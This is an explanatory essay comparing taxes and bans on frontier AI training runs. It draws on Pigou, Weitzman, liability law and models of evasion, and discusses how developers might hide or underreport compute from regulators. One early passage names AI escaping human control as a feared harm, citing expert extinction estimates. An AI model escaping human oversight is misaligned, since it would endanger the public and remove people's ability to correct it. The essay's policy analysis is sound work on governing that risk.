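# Taxing or banning frontier AI training runs: which leads to less evasion?

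## The two policies and what counts as evasion

Companies make AI models, such as those behind chatbots, by passing huge amounts of data through specialised computer chips for weeks or months. This computation is called a *training run*, and the largest runs of their time are *frontier runs*. Some researchers and politicians believe that frontier runs endanger people who have no part in them. A government that agrees can tax each frontier run at a rate equal to the damage it expects, or ban frontier runs altogether. Some developers will try to evade either policy. Some people expect more evasion under a ban, because forbidding something that people want tends to create traffickers. Others expect less, because inspectors can spot a banned run more easily than an undertaxed one.

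### Training runs and the danger to outsiders

A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to make the model better at its task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This definition covers both the long first pass over general data (pre-training) and the later rounds of refinement (post-training). If a rule covered only pre-training, post-training would be neither taxed nor banned.

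*Compute* means either the hardware or the amount of calculation, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip often used as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). A run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s nearly four months, working without pause at full rated speed.

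Only a handful of organisations can carry out a frontier training run, and they cannot easily hide it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Regulators can see and count chips, which makes them easier to track than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy.

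Large training runs cause worry because more training compute, with more data and more parameters, reduces a model's prediction errors quite smoothly and also brings new practical abilities, though less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may well be right, but this gives little comfort, because the danger of an ability such as designing a pathogen depends on whether the answer works. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

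The two harms discussed most are that people could use a capable model to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that the model itself could escape human control. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think loss of control would plausibly end in human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about that bad, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. The survey measures opinion rather than actual danger, but it explains why governments have started to ask about these risks.

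The size of a training run is a rough guide to how capable or dangerous the model will be. A small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertising copy, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

### A price or a prohibition

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, or more plainly, *external damage*. Arthur Pigou, the British economist who set out the idea in 1920, used the example of factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Neither the factory's owner nor its customers pay for the cleaning. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) treats catastrophic AI risk as an externality too, because the developer keeps the gains from a frontier model while everyone, including people not yet born, bears the small chance of disaster.

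A *Pigovian tax* is a tax equal to the external damage that one more unit of an activity causes. If burning another tonne of coal does £30 of harm to the neighbours, the tax is £30 a tonne. An owner who would earn £50 from burning that tonne burns it and pays the tax, while an owner who would earn £20 doesn't burn it. The same rule can apply to training runs. Let V be what a run is worth to its developer after ordinary costs, and let D be the damage it can be expected to do to others. With a tax of D, an honest developer goes ahead only when V is greater than D. Much of the tax's appeal is that the government doesn't need to know V, though it does need to know D.

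*Prohibition* makes no exception for activities worth more than the harm they risk. No driver can pay in advance for permission to drive drunk, however urgent the journey. A ban on training runs above a stated size would likewise stop every honest developer from exceeding that size, even one whose run is worth ten times the damage it risks.

Faivre and Cen raise the obvious objection to the tax, that firms may treat it as a fee and carry on as long as paying remains profitable. They count this as both a strength and a weakness. By Pigou's reasoning, a firm with a sufficiently valuable use should pay the tax and carry on.

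### The law in December 2026, and one detailed proposal for a ban

No jurisdiction appears to tax or forbid training runs by their size. Governments have instead enacted *thresholds*, amounts of compute above which developers must give them information and take precautions. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue against the classification (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Commission estimates that a run of that size costs tens of millions.

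California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reporting, and prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A US executive order from October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

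So a developer who hid a very large training run in California today would be evading a duty to report. Reporting is much less burdensome than paying a tax or obeying a ban, so we won't learn much about evasion of either from how well developers comply with that duty.

Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which is the closest policy to a tax on training runs. Faivre and Cen believe it is the first of its kind in the United States. Others have proposed taxing compute, tokens or chips. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres but would not restrict training runs in existing ones. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a broader bill in September 2026, which Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,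 considered unlikely to pass Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned system by what it can do, such as match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and contains no FLOP figure. Individuals who violate or circumvent the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. A definition based on capability tracks the danger more closely than one based on size, but it leaves developers unsure before a run whether the run is legal. If they cannot tell where the limit is, it is unclear whether crossing it counts as evasion.

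Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed ban by size, as a draft treaty for a coalition under American and Chinese leadership. It has these tiers:

| Size of run | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

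In the middle tier, the developer would show officials its code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run before it started. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. The separate limit on post-training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many of which are free to download. A treaty cannot recall those, but it can forbid large improvements to them.

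The treaty would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) to sit in a declared and monitored facility. At a realistic but optimistic pace, 16 H100s perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. A hobbyist with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the middle tier, but a forbidden run on the same machines would take impractically long.

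Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They chose 10^24 because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves a margin for improved algorithms. Some near-frontier models in 2025 were trained with slightly more compute than that, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24. The threshold is a thousand times below Sacks's figure for the frontier in late 2026, so it would ban much more than frontier runs. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, though they think superintelligence is an exception.

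### Four invented cases

Suppose one policy bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and another taxes runs above the same threshold at a flat rate per FLOP. People tend to call every way around such rules evasion, but some are legal.

If a developer carries out a run of 10^26 FLOP and reports only half of it, it halves its tax bill. This is *evasion*, which means breaking the rule by concealment or false reporting. The same lie doesn't help under the ban, because the reported half is still 50 times over the limit. Halving the figure helps under the ban only if the true size is between one and two times the limit, and a developer with a much larger run has to hide nearly all of it. A developer can therefore gain from partial underreporting at any run size under the tax, while the ban mostly pushes large violators towards complete secrecy.

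Another developer stops at 9.9×10^23 FLOP. Under both policies this is *avoidance*, which means lawfully changing what one does so that the rule does not apply. The government may be content with this at first, because it wanted smaller runs, but should become less so as smaller runs produce more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run just under the line would produce a model as able as one from a run of 2.7×10^25 FLOP today. Whether avoidance works also depends on how the rule is drafted. A developer who splits one big run into several small ones avoids a rule that counts each run separately, but gains nothing under the EU AI Act, which adds up the compute from pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

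A third company moves its run abroad. This is lawful *relocation* if the law covers only runs on national territory, but an undeclared foreign run is evasion if the law applies to the company wherever it operates. Moving the run would spare the country that imposed the rule the data centre's noise, water use and electricity demand, but the effects of an engineered pandemic or an AI beyond human control would not stay abroad. Relocation can therefore reduce recorded evasion to zero without reducing the danger to that country's own citizens, and can increase the danger if the new host has no rules.

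The last developer trains on smuggled chips. Smuggling breaks an export control or a customs rule, whatever happens to the chips afterwards. The run itself is a *black-market run* only if the developer carries it out secretly in breach of the tax or the ban. A developer could in principle train on smuggled chips but declare the run and pay the tax. In a country with no rule on training, the run would not evade anything. Most people who smuggle chips will presumably hide the run as well, but the number of smuggled chips does not measure the number of secret runs.

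### Less evasion by which measure?

One could measure evasion by the number of secret runs, their total compute, or the danger from the largest. These measures can give different answers. If one country has 20 secret runs of 2×10^24 FLOP each and another has a single secret run of 3×10^25 FLOP, the first has more runs and more total compute, but the second may have the most dangerous run.

| | Country A | Country B |
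|---|---|---|
| Number of secret runs | 20 | 1 |
| Compute in secret runs | 4×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^25 FLOP |
| Largest secret run | 2×10^24 FLOP | 3×10^25 FLOP |

Country B does better on the first two measures, but its one secret run is 15 times the size of any hidden in Country A. If damage rose in proportion to compute, the total would be the right measure. If dangerous abilities appear only above some unknown size, the largest run deserves most of the attention, and B is probably worse off. The second assumption seems closer to what people fear about catastrophic risk. For lost tax revenue or respect for the law, the total or the count is more relevant.

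The half-reported run doesn't count as a secret run, because the authorities know it exists. Yet its undeclared half, 5×10^25 FLOP, is more than all the secret compute in either imaginary country. Comparing a tax with a ban by counting secret runs therefore misses under-reporting, the kind of cheating that a tax encourages most.

Training runs can be dangerous even when no one evades the policy. Suppose a run is worth $3 billion to its developer and has an expected damage of $1 billion. Under a Pigovian tax, the developer pays $1 billion and trains the model openly. There is no evasion by any measure, but the expected damage is still $1 billion unless the government spends the tax revenue on protection.

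Suppose ten developers each want to carry out such a run, though not all of them value it so highly. Under the tax, six pay and go ahead, four give up and none cheats. Under the ban, eight give up and two go ahead in secret. The tax leads to less evasion, but it also leads to six runs rather than two. A secret run may be more dangerous than an open one because no outsider checks its safety, or less dangerous if hiding keeps it small. With these numbers, the ban leaves more total danger only if each secret run is more than three times as dangerous as each open one.

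That does not show that the ban is better, because the six taxed runs also have value. By Pigou's test, they should go ahead if the tax equals the expected damage. If the tax is too low, some of them would do more harm than they are worth, even though there would still be no evaders.

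## Setting the tax at the expected damage of a training run

To set a Pigouvian tax on training runs, a government has to estimate D, the expected damage to outsiders. For factory smoke, it could start from the neighbours' laundry bills. There has been no AI catastrophe whose damage it could measure, and informed people disagree by a factor of a hundred about how likely one is. Depending on which estimate the government uses, the tax might be one that a large developer could pay or one so high that it is effectively a ban.

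### From damage to a tax bill

A training run of size x is worth V(x) to its developer and causes expected damage D(x) to others. A developer who pays no tax picks the size that maximizes V(x). The best size for society as a whole maximizes V(x) − D(x), and is normally smaller. If the government charges a tax equal to D(x), the developer keeps V(x) − D(x), and so picks the size that is best for society. At that size, the last unit of compute adds as much damage as value, so V′(x) = D′(x), and the tax on that unit is D′(x), the marginal external damage.

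For a catastrophe, D(x) = p(x) × L, where L is the cost of the catastrophe and p(x) is how much the run raises its probability. If the probability is 3% without the run and 3.01% with it, p(x) is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, and the developer owes L/10,000.

If L is $10 trillion, the tax on a run that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a loss is $1 billion. The $10 trillion is invented but not unreasonable, since *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. The tax would exceed the computing cost of any run so far, as the most expensive cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A leading developer could still pay it. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third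 quarter of 2026, so the tax would equal about nine days of that spending.

If a training run adds a 1 in 100 chance of $10 trillion in damage, its developer owes $100 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it could just about pay, but it would have little reason to. The tax would equal about three years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, when the company took in $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and rivals usually overtake a frontier model within months. A developer that expected one run to give it a permanent lead might value the run at more than $100 billion. For any other developer, the tax exceeds the value of the run and works as a ban.

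The tax, p × L, exceeds the value of the run, V, when p is greater than V/L. If L is $10 trillion, a run worth $3 billion becomes unprofitable once it adds more than 3 in 10,000 to the risk, and a run worth $30 billion once it adds more than 3 in 1,000. Above that threshold, the developer has the same choice as under a ban, to abandon the run or hide it. Any argument that taxes cause less evasion than bans therefore applies only to taxes that some developers would choose to pay.

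### Whose probability, and what price for extinction?

Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while one in ten put it at 25% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, puts it above 50%. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who like Hinton have won computer science's Turing Award, think such fears are overblown. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites another study in which the 25th- and 75th-percentile forecasts of the extreme risks differed about 100-fold, which matches the gap between the $1 billion tax and the $100 billion one.

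If a government averages experts' estimates, the most worried experts largely set the tax. Suppose half the experts say that a run adds a 1 in 10,000 risk and half say 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, and the tax is about $50 billion. If the optimists cut their estimate to zero, the tax would hardly change. This is the right result if both groups deserve equal weight, but the government would still need some way of deciding which experts to include.

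These surveys also cover the total risk from AI, but the tax depends on the risk that a single run adds. If a hundred frontier runs shared a 5% risk equally, each would add about 0.05% and be taxed $5 billion. Nobody knows how to divide the total, and the shares are almost certainly unequal.

The damage from a catastrophe is as hard to estimate in money as its probability is to estimate. Insurers don't provide a price because they don't cover extreme AI catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that they have no stable record of past losses from which to set premiums, and that one disaster could exceed any single insurer's capital. No market prices human extinction either, because nobody would be left to collect a payout.

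Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a figure from the value American agencies place on each life a rule saves, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. For roughly 340 million Americans, a 1% risk of extinction comes to $34 trillion, and certain extinction to $3.4 quadrillion. If the tax used $3.4 quadrillion instead of the $10 trillion, a run worth $30 billion would become unprofitable once it added an extinction risk of about 1 in 110,000.

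That total leaves out everyone outside the United States and all future generations. Jones excludes future generations from his main calculation because valuing them raises hard philosophical questions. Including either group would raise the tax. So if extinction is a possible outcome, and a frontier run adds even a very small chance of it, the Pigovian tax amounts to a ban on the run. People who favour the tax because it is milder than a ban must believe that the added risk is tiny, or that the likely catastrophes are much smaller than extinction.

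### The first run at a new level and the tenth

The simplest tax would charge the same amount for every FLOP. Sammet and Wale proposed something close to this at an AI governance hackathon. Their tax rises with the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data used to train it, and it spares small models. In their example, the original ChatGPT model would have owed $1 billion, about 200 times the training cost they assumed, while a model that detects skin cancer would have owed very little.

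The first commenter on the proposal questioned the comparison with carbon taxes. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, so charging them all the same rate makes sense. But the first company to train a model at a new level of ability moves the whole field forward, and a company that later trains a similar model adds much less danger.

A flat rate can allow a run that does more harm than it is worth, and it can also stop runs that are worth doing. Suppose ten developers each plan a run of the same size. The first run adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $10 trillion loss, or $10 billion of expected damage. Each of the other nine adds a 1 in 100,000 chance, or $100 million. The expected damage totals $10.9 billion, so a flat rate that raises that amount charges each developer $1.09 billion. If the first run is worth $3 billion to its developer, it goes ahead, even though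 its expected damage is more than three times its value. If each of the other runs is worth $500 million, the tax stops them, even though each is worth five times its expected damage.

The commenter suggested a levy on models above some fraction of the current frontier, rising with the distance above it. This would bring the charge closer to the damage, but it would also reward waiting. Followers already have an advantage, because most of a developer's research compute goes on finding out what works, which they can learn from the leader. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and that a competitor who learns from the frontier could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost. A large extra tax on going first would make every developer want to be second. This might be the tax's best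 feature for a government that wants to slow the frontier.

The argument assumes that danger comes mainly from advancing the frontier, which the commenter admitted was an intuition. This assumption fits the fear of a race towards uncontrollable AI, but it fits misuse less well, because the tenth company to hold a model that can design a pathogen may be the one that guards it badly. "Added" danger is also hard to define when several companies are close together. The leader can say that a rival would have trained the same model a month later, so its own run adds only a month of danger. If every company says this and the tax office agrees, they all pay almost nothing while the total risk keeps rising.

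### Could the right tax be a subsidy?

Economist Brian Albrecht questions whether the tax should be positive at all. He points out in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026) that Pigou's rule also implies a subsidy for activities that benefit outsiders. He suggests that compute has two such benefits. Chip makers learn by producing, which makes later chips cheaper for everyone. AI may also be a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, whose inventors earn only a small part of the value that others eventually build on it.

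If E is the external benefit of a run, the correct tax is D − E. A run with $1 billion of expected damage and $1.5 billion of external benefit should receive a $500 million subsidy. Albrecht makes this point cautiously. He concedes that most of the learning may happen inside Nvidia, in which case it isn't external, and he distrusts arguments from externalities in general because they can turn into "just asserting AI is wonderful or going to kill us."

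Jones is right that a government must count the benefits as well as the harms. But the benefits he counts come from making chips and using models across the whole economy, while the feared catastrophes come mostly from the largest training runs. A government could subsidise compute in general and still tax frontier runs. E would also have to be enormous to cancel a $100 billion charge, though it could be if AI saved many lives. Jones mentions his earlier finding that people might rationally accept fairly large risks from an AI that reduced mortality.

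Albrecht also cites economists' rule against taxing business inputs, which is meant to avoid raising the price of everything further down the supply chain. That rule is about raising revenue with the least waste, so it does not apply to a tax meant to correct a harm.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and limits

Suppose the government must set either a tax rate per unit of compute or a maximum amount of compute, and can't change it for a while. It doesn't know exactly how much developers value compute, so it will get either number somewhat wrong. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* which mistake does more harm.

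He wrote about producing a good, such as clean air, with benefit B and cost C. Here the good is restraint, meaning compute that developers leave unused. Its benefit is the damage avoided, and its cost is the value that developers give up. The advantage of the best price over the best quantity is approximately

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

The term σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, which here means how far wrong it tends to be about the worth of another unit of compute. C″ is positive and measures how fast that worth falls as a run grows. B″ is negative, and its size measures how fast the damage from another unit rises. Writing c for C″ and d for the size of B″ gives a simpler version:

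Δ ≈ σ²(c − d)/(2c²)

So a tax is better when c is larger than d, and a limit is better when d is larger than c.

Suppose a developer values each unit of compute at θ more than the government thought. A limit holds the run at the planned size, but under a tax the developer enlarges it by θ/c units. This gains the developer θ²/(2c) after tax and causes dθ²/(2c²) of damage that the tax doesn't cover. The average of θ² is σ², so subtracting the average uncovered damage from the average gain gives the formula.

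Let one unit be 10^26 FLOP. Suppose each further unit is worth $1 billion less than the one before, and the government's estimate of a unit's worth is typically off by $1 billion. If each further unit does $0.5 billion more damage than the one before, the tax does better than the limit by $250 million. If each does $4 billion more, the limit does better than the tax by $1.5 billion.

AI may well resemble the second case. If a dangerous ability appears somewhere above 10^27 FLOP, damage climbs very steeply there, and a developer keener than expected may pay the tax and train past the danger point, which a limit would have prevented. Weitzman noted that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, because Δ falls without bound as damage steepens or as c approaches zero. When c is low, developers want the hundredth unit almost as much as the first, so a small error in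 the tax rate leads to a much larger run. His approximation assumes smooth curves, though, so for a sudden jump in danger it shows which policy is better but not by how much.

Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula because it hurts both policies equally, so it does not by itself favour a limit. The exception is when the government's errors about value and damage are positively correlated. An ability to find software flaws, for example, makes a model both more profitable and more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would then do the most training when the harm is greatest. To correct for this, Weitzman subtracts the covariance of the two errors, divided by c, from the tax's advantage. If both errors are typically $1 billion a unit and their correlation is 0.5, the correction is $500 million, which turns the tax's $250 million advantage above into a $250 million disadvantage.

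The small number of frontier developers further weakens the case for a tax. When a tax applies to many independent firms, those that can cut back cheaply do so, and the rest pay. A few companies with similar technology behave more like one firm, so a tax has less of this advantage. Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that when governments compete, each country should still follow the basic rule of comparing its own two slopes, provided that the countries' uncertainties are independent.

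### A tax that rises with the danger

Weitzman compared a limit with a fixed-rate tax. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, see no good reason to fix the rate. If damage rises steeply, the tax can too. Income tax already has rising rates, which people can look up in a table.

A limit on the size of training runs is equivalent to a tax that is zero up to the permitted size and infinite above it. A government that can choose any tax schedule could choose that one, so the best schedule is at least as good as the best limit. Finding the best schedule also takes less information, because the government needs to estimate only the expected damage at each size. To find the best limit, it must also estimate how much developers value compute.

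In the table below, damage rises with the square of a run's size. The last column shows a flat rate that is correct at 10^27 FLOP. All the probabilities are invented.

| Size of run | Added chance of a $10 trillion loss | Expected damage, and so the correct tax | Flat-rate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
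| 10^28 FLOP | 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $10 billion |

A developer whose largest run is worth $20 billion would pay the flat rate and go ahead, even though the run's expected harm is five times its value. The rising schedule would stop the run, and so would a limit at 10^27 FLOP. A well-designed tax and a well-placed limit therefore have much the same effect on the runs that people fear most. They differ for smaller runs, where only the tax makes developers pay for moderate risks.

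Kaplow and Shavell's logic holds, but a steep schedule has practical weaknesses. Developers can reduce their tax by splitting their runs. A developer would owe $10 billion for ten runs of 10^27 FLOP, but $100 billion for a single run of 10^28. Sammet and Wale preferred a charge proportional to data partly for this reason, because the total is the same however a developer divides the work. A steep schedule also weakens faster when algorithms improve. If developers need only a third of the compute for the same ability, a flat-rate bill for that ability falls to a third, but a bill that rises with the square of compute falls to a ninth. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit, so the government would have to keep updating either the schedule or the limit.

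Kaplow and Shavell concede that even a rising tax is not ideal when several firms jointly cause the harm, because the right charge for each firm depends on what the others do and no firm knows its bill in advance. They expect firms to learn to predict it after a modest number of periods. That is reasonable for firms that emit sulphur every week, but a frontier developer makes only a few very large runs before the technology changes, which may be too few to learn from.

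### Revising the tax after an irreversible mistake

A government limited to a flat tax rate can still change that rate over time. Kaplow and Shavell argue that it will learn from how firms respond. If firms pollute more than expected, they must value polluting more than the government thought, and it can raise the rate. Weitzman agreed that his comparison of taxes and quantity limits would no longer matter if a government could adjust continually and firms responded at once.

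If a government taxes smoke too lightly, it can raise the rate the next year, and the extra pollution in the meantime is tolerable. With frontier AI, a single year at too low a rate may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose the government charges $1 billion for a run whose true expected damage is $100 billion. A developer who values the run at $3 billion pays and goes ahead. By the time the government raises the rate, everyone has already faced the 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and people can still copy the model and the knowledge behind it.

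The government would probably not discover its mistake either. Officials can learn something about a run's value from the developer's payment, but nothing about its danger. Even a run with a 1 in 100 risk of disaster ends without one 99 times in 100. Suppose officials initially think each run is equally likely to carry a 1 in 100 risk or a 1 in 10,000 risk. After ten runs without a catastrophe, they should still give the higher figure a probability of about 47%. They could learn much more from near misses and tests of dangerous abilities, so it is still worth being able to revise the tax.

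Koh and Sanguanmoo study a developer who learns privately about a technology while developing it, under a regulator who can't know what the developer will learn. They assume that development is irreversible, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. They look for the policy with the best result in the worst case. A tax proportional to the amount of research can do unboundedly badly. In the worst case, the developer sees no bad news, grows slightly more confident at each step, and continues past the point where the regulator would have stopped. The best policy by this standard charges a fixed fee to take part and nothing more up to a hard limit, where development must stop. If the regulator learns more about safety, it can move the limit.

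This is good support for a limit, but only if we judge policies by their worst case. Kaplow and Shavell judge by the average, and by that standard a tax equal to expected damage is still better. A limit can also be an irreversible mistake if the government sets it above the point where the danger begins. But a limit that is too high still caps the size of the mistake, while a flat tax that is too low allows a run as large as someone is willing to pay for.

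### Liability after the event

Courts could instead make developers pay for damage after it happens. If a run has probability p of causing a loss L, and the developer must pay L when it does, the expected bill is p × L, the same as the tax, but the government doesn't need to estimate p. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, proposes strict liability for frontier developers, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

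A company can't pay more in damages than it has. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic could cover about 1.3% of a $10 trillion loss. For a run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that loss, its expected payment would be about $13 million instead of $1 billion. Its shares would probably add little, since they would lose most of their value after such a disaster. After an extinction it would pay nothing, because there would be no court or claimant. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm is ten times greater.

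Noema suggests punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. These could work only if courts imposed them for smaller accidents that the company survives, since increasing an award that already bankrupts the company has no effect. Friedman would make the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible one can't, in proportion to their own riskiness. Five companies with $131 billion each could cover only about 6.5% of the $10 trillion. The rule might be more useful for giving each company a reason to watch its rivals, and perhaps to report a hidden run.

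The effect of liability also depends on what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues show that even if companies could pay for all the damage, optimistic ones would take too many risks. If the government puts the added risk at 1 in 1,000 and the developer puts it at 1 in 100,000, the government expects $10 billion of damage while the developer expects to pay $100 million. A tax in advance makes the developer pay the government's figure. In their model, even this tax isn't quite enough, because the ideal tax also depends on private beliefs that developers would misreport to lower their bills. They recommend a limited trial release followed by official approval or withdrawal. That approach suits harms that appear during use better than harms that a finished model could cause at once.

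Chen and Hua similarly conclude that liability can deal efficiently with ordinary AI accidents, but that rules directly limiting extreme risks can do better for those risks. A tax avoids the bankruptcy problem by collecting the money before the run, while the developer can still pay. But the government can tax only the runs it knows about. Liability can still apply to a secret run after it causes harm, if the harm is small enough to leave the defendant solvent and investigators can trace it to the right machine.

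## What a developer gains and risks by evading

Hiding a training run costs money and may lead to punishment, so a developer must decide whether it is worthwhile. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. He thought criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. Although this may not explain murder well, it should fit a company deciding whether to pay a billion-dollar tax.

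### The same run under a ban and under a tax

As before, V is what a run is worth to its developer. Let T be the tax, K the cost of concealment, F the penalty, and q the probability that the authorities catch and punish the developer. Hiding the run costs K + qF on average. Suppose for now that K, q and F are the same under both policies, and that the developer keeps its model even after paying the penalty.

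Under a ban, a developer who obeys earns nothing from the run, so it breaks the ban when

V > K + qF

Under a tax, a developer who obeys can still carry out the run and keep V − T. By evading, it gains only the tax, or the whole value of the run if the tax is higher than that. So it evades when

min(T, V) > K + qF

where min(T, V) is the smaller of T and V.

Suppose a training run is worth $3 billion to a developer, the tax on it is $1 billion, concealing it costs $0.4 billion and the penalty for evasion is $4 billion. If the chance of detection is 25%, evasion costs $1.4 billion on average. The developer would break a ban, because the run is worth $3 billion, but would pay the tax, because evasion would save only $1 billion.

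| Chance of detection | Average cost of evasion | Under a $1 billion tax | Under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8 billion | Evades | Evades |
| 25% | $1.4 billion | Pays | Evades |
| 50% | $2.4 billion | Pays | Evades |
| 70% | $3.2 billion | Pays | Obeys |

Tax evasion pays only if the chance of detection is below 15%, while breaking the ban pays up to 65%.

These numbers are invented, but the concealment cost is plausible. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect training from its regular rhythm in a data centre's electricity use. The best disguise the researchers found needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model, which would add $400 million to a run with $430 million of compute. After a day, the detector still caught about six in seven disguised runs. If the authorities punished every run it caught, evasion would cost about $3.8 billion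 on average, and the developer would obey both policies. The assumed 25% chance of detection therefore fits a data centre whose power use nobody is measuring.

### How high a tax can go before developers hide

When evasion costs $1.4 billion on average, no developer hides a whole run to avoid a $1 billion tax, however valuable the run is. If the tax rises to $2 billion, every developer whose run is worth more than $1.4 billion hides it. The same developers would break a ban, so a tax that exceeds the cost of evasion leads to as many secret runs as a ban does. In practice, the number of secret runs would rise more gradually with the tax, because evasion costs some developers less than others.

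To deter evasion, the penalty must be greater than (T − K)/q. For the $1 billion tax and a 25% chance of detection, that is $2.4 billion. For the $100 billion tax that the more pessimistic estimates of danger imply, it is about $398 billion, three times what Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. A fine can't deter evasion of a tax that high, because the developer couldn't pay the fine.

### Hiding part of a run

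The discussion so far has assumed that the developer hides either the whole run or none of it. In 1972 Allingham and Sandmo published a model of income tax in which people choose how much to hide, much as an investor chooses how much to put into a risky asset. Sandmo later explained in *An Evasive Topic* that a taxpayer in this model hides some income whenever the tax rate exceeds the probability of detection times the penalty rate. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, the taxpayer hides some income unless the chance of detection is at least 50%.

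If the developer that owes $1 billion reports only half its compute, it saves $500 million. A penalty of twice the hidden tax would be $1 billion, or $250 million on average at a 25% chance of detection. Underreporting is therefore profitable if concealment costs less than $250 million, which seems likely when the developer doesn't have to hide the run itself. In the earlier example, the developer paid in full only because the $4 billion penalty didn't depend on how much it hid. A penalty proportional to the hidden tax must be at least four times that tax to prevent cheating at 25% detection.

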